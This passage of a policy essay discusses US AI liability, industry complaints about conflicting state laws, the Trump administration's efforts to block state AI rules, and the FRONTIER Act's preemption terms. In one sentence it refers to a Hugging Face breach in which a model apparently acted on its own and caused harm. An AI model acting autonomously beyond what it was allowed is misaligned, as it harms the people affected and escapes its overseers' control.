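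Certification of that kind would bring back the problem of the friendly auditor, because developers would choose the most lenient certifier. A certificate also provides little information about faults that the developer discovers after it is issued. American courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of care that a victim can still rebut. That approach seems about right for AI, because the rules will often be out of date by the time of an accident.

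### One rulebook or fifty

The technology industry's main complaint is about conflicting state laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gives the example of states that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the information the sites could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the CCIA's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

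The complaint is weaker against laws on catastrophic risk than against state AI laws in general. The California and New York laws place similar requirements on a handful of companies that can easily afford lawyers. A small business that uses a chatbot has no duties under either law.

Others worry more about China than about paperwork. Senator Joni Ernst told the September hearing that the United States must keep innovating to avoid falling behind, and RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) argues that heavy liability would have a chilling effect. It compares Hawley's plan to making a car manufacturer pay for a bank robbery because the robbers drove its car. The comparison is fair when criminals misuse a model, but it doesn't fit the Hugging Face breach, in which the model acted on its own. The worry about innovation is harder to dismiss,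 since liability would make some useful research too expensive, but developers would bear that cost mainly in proportion to the harm their systems do.

The Trump administration shares these worries and has tried to stop the states. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that a Republican's bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers was "unfixable", and the bill died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His administration does sometimes intervene, as it did with its order to Anthropic in June. But when intervention depends on one president's judgement, developers have no settled rule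 to follow and victims have nothing to enforce.

The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, covers developers above the same 10²⁶ threshold. It would bar states from imposing new duties on them concerning transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave generally applicable state law in place (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026), so victims could probably still sue for negligence. But they would have less evidence if the federal duties turned out weaker than the state ones or the federal government did not enforce them.

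In November Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would remain in force. Her revised version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed an AI bill, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to reach the two-thirds majorities required to override him.
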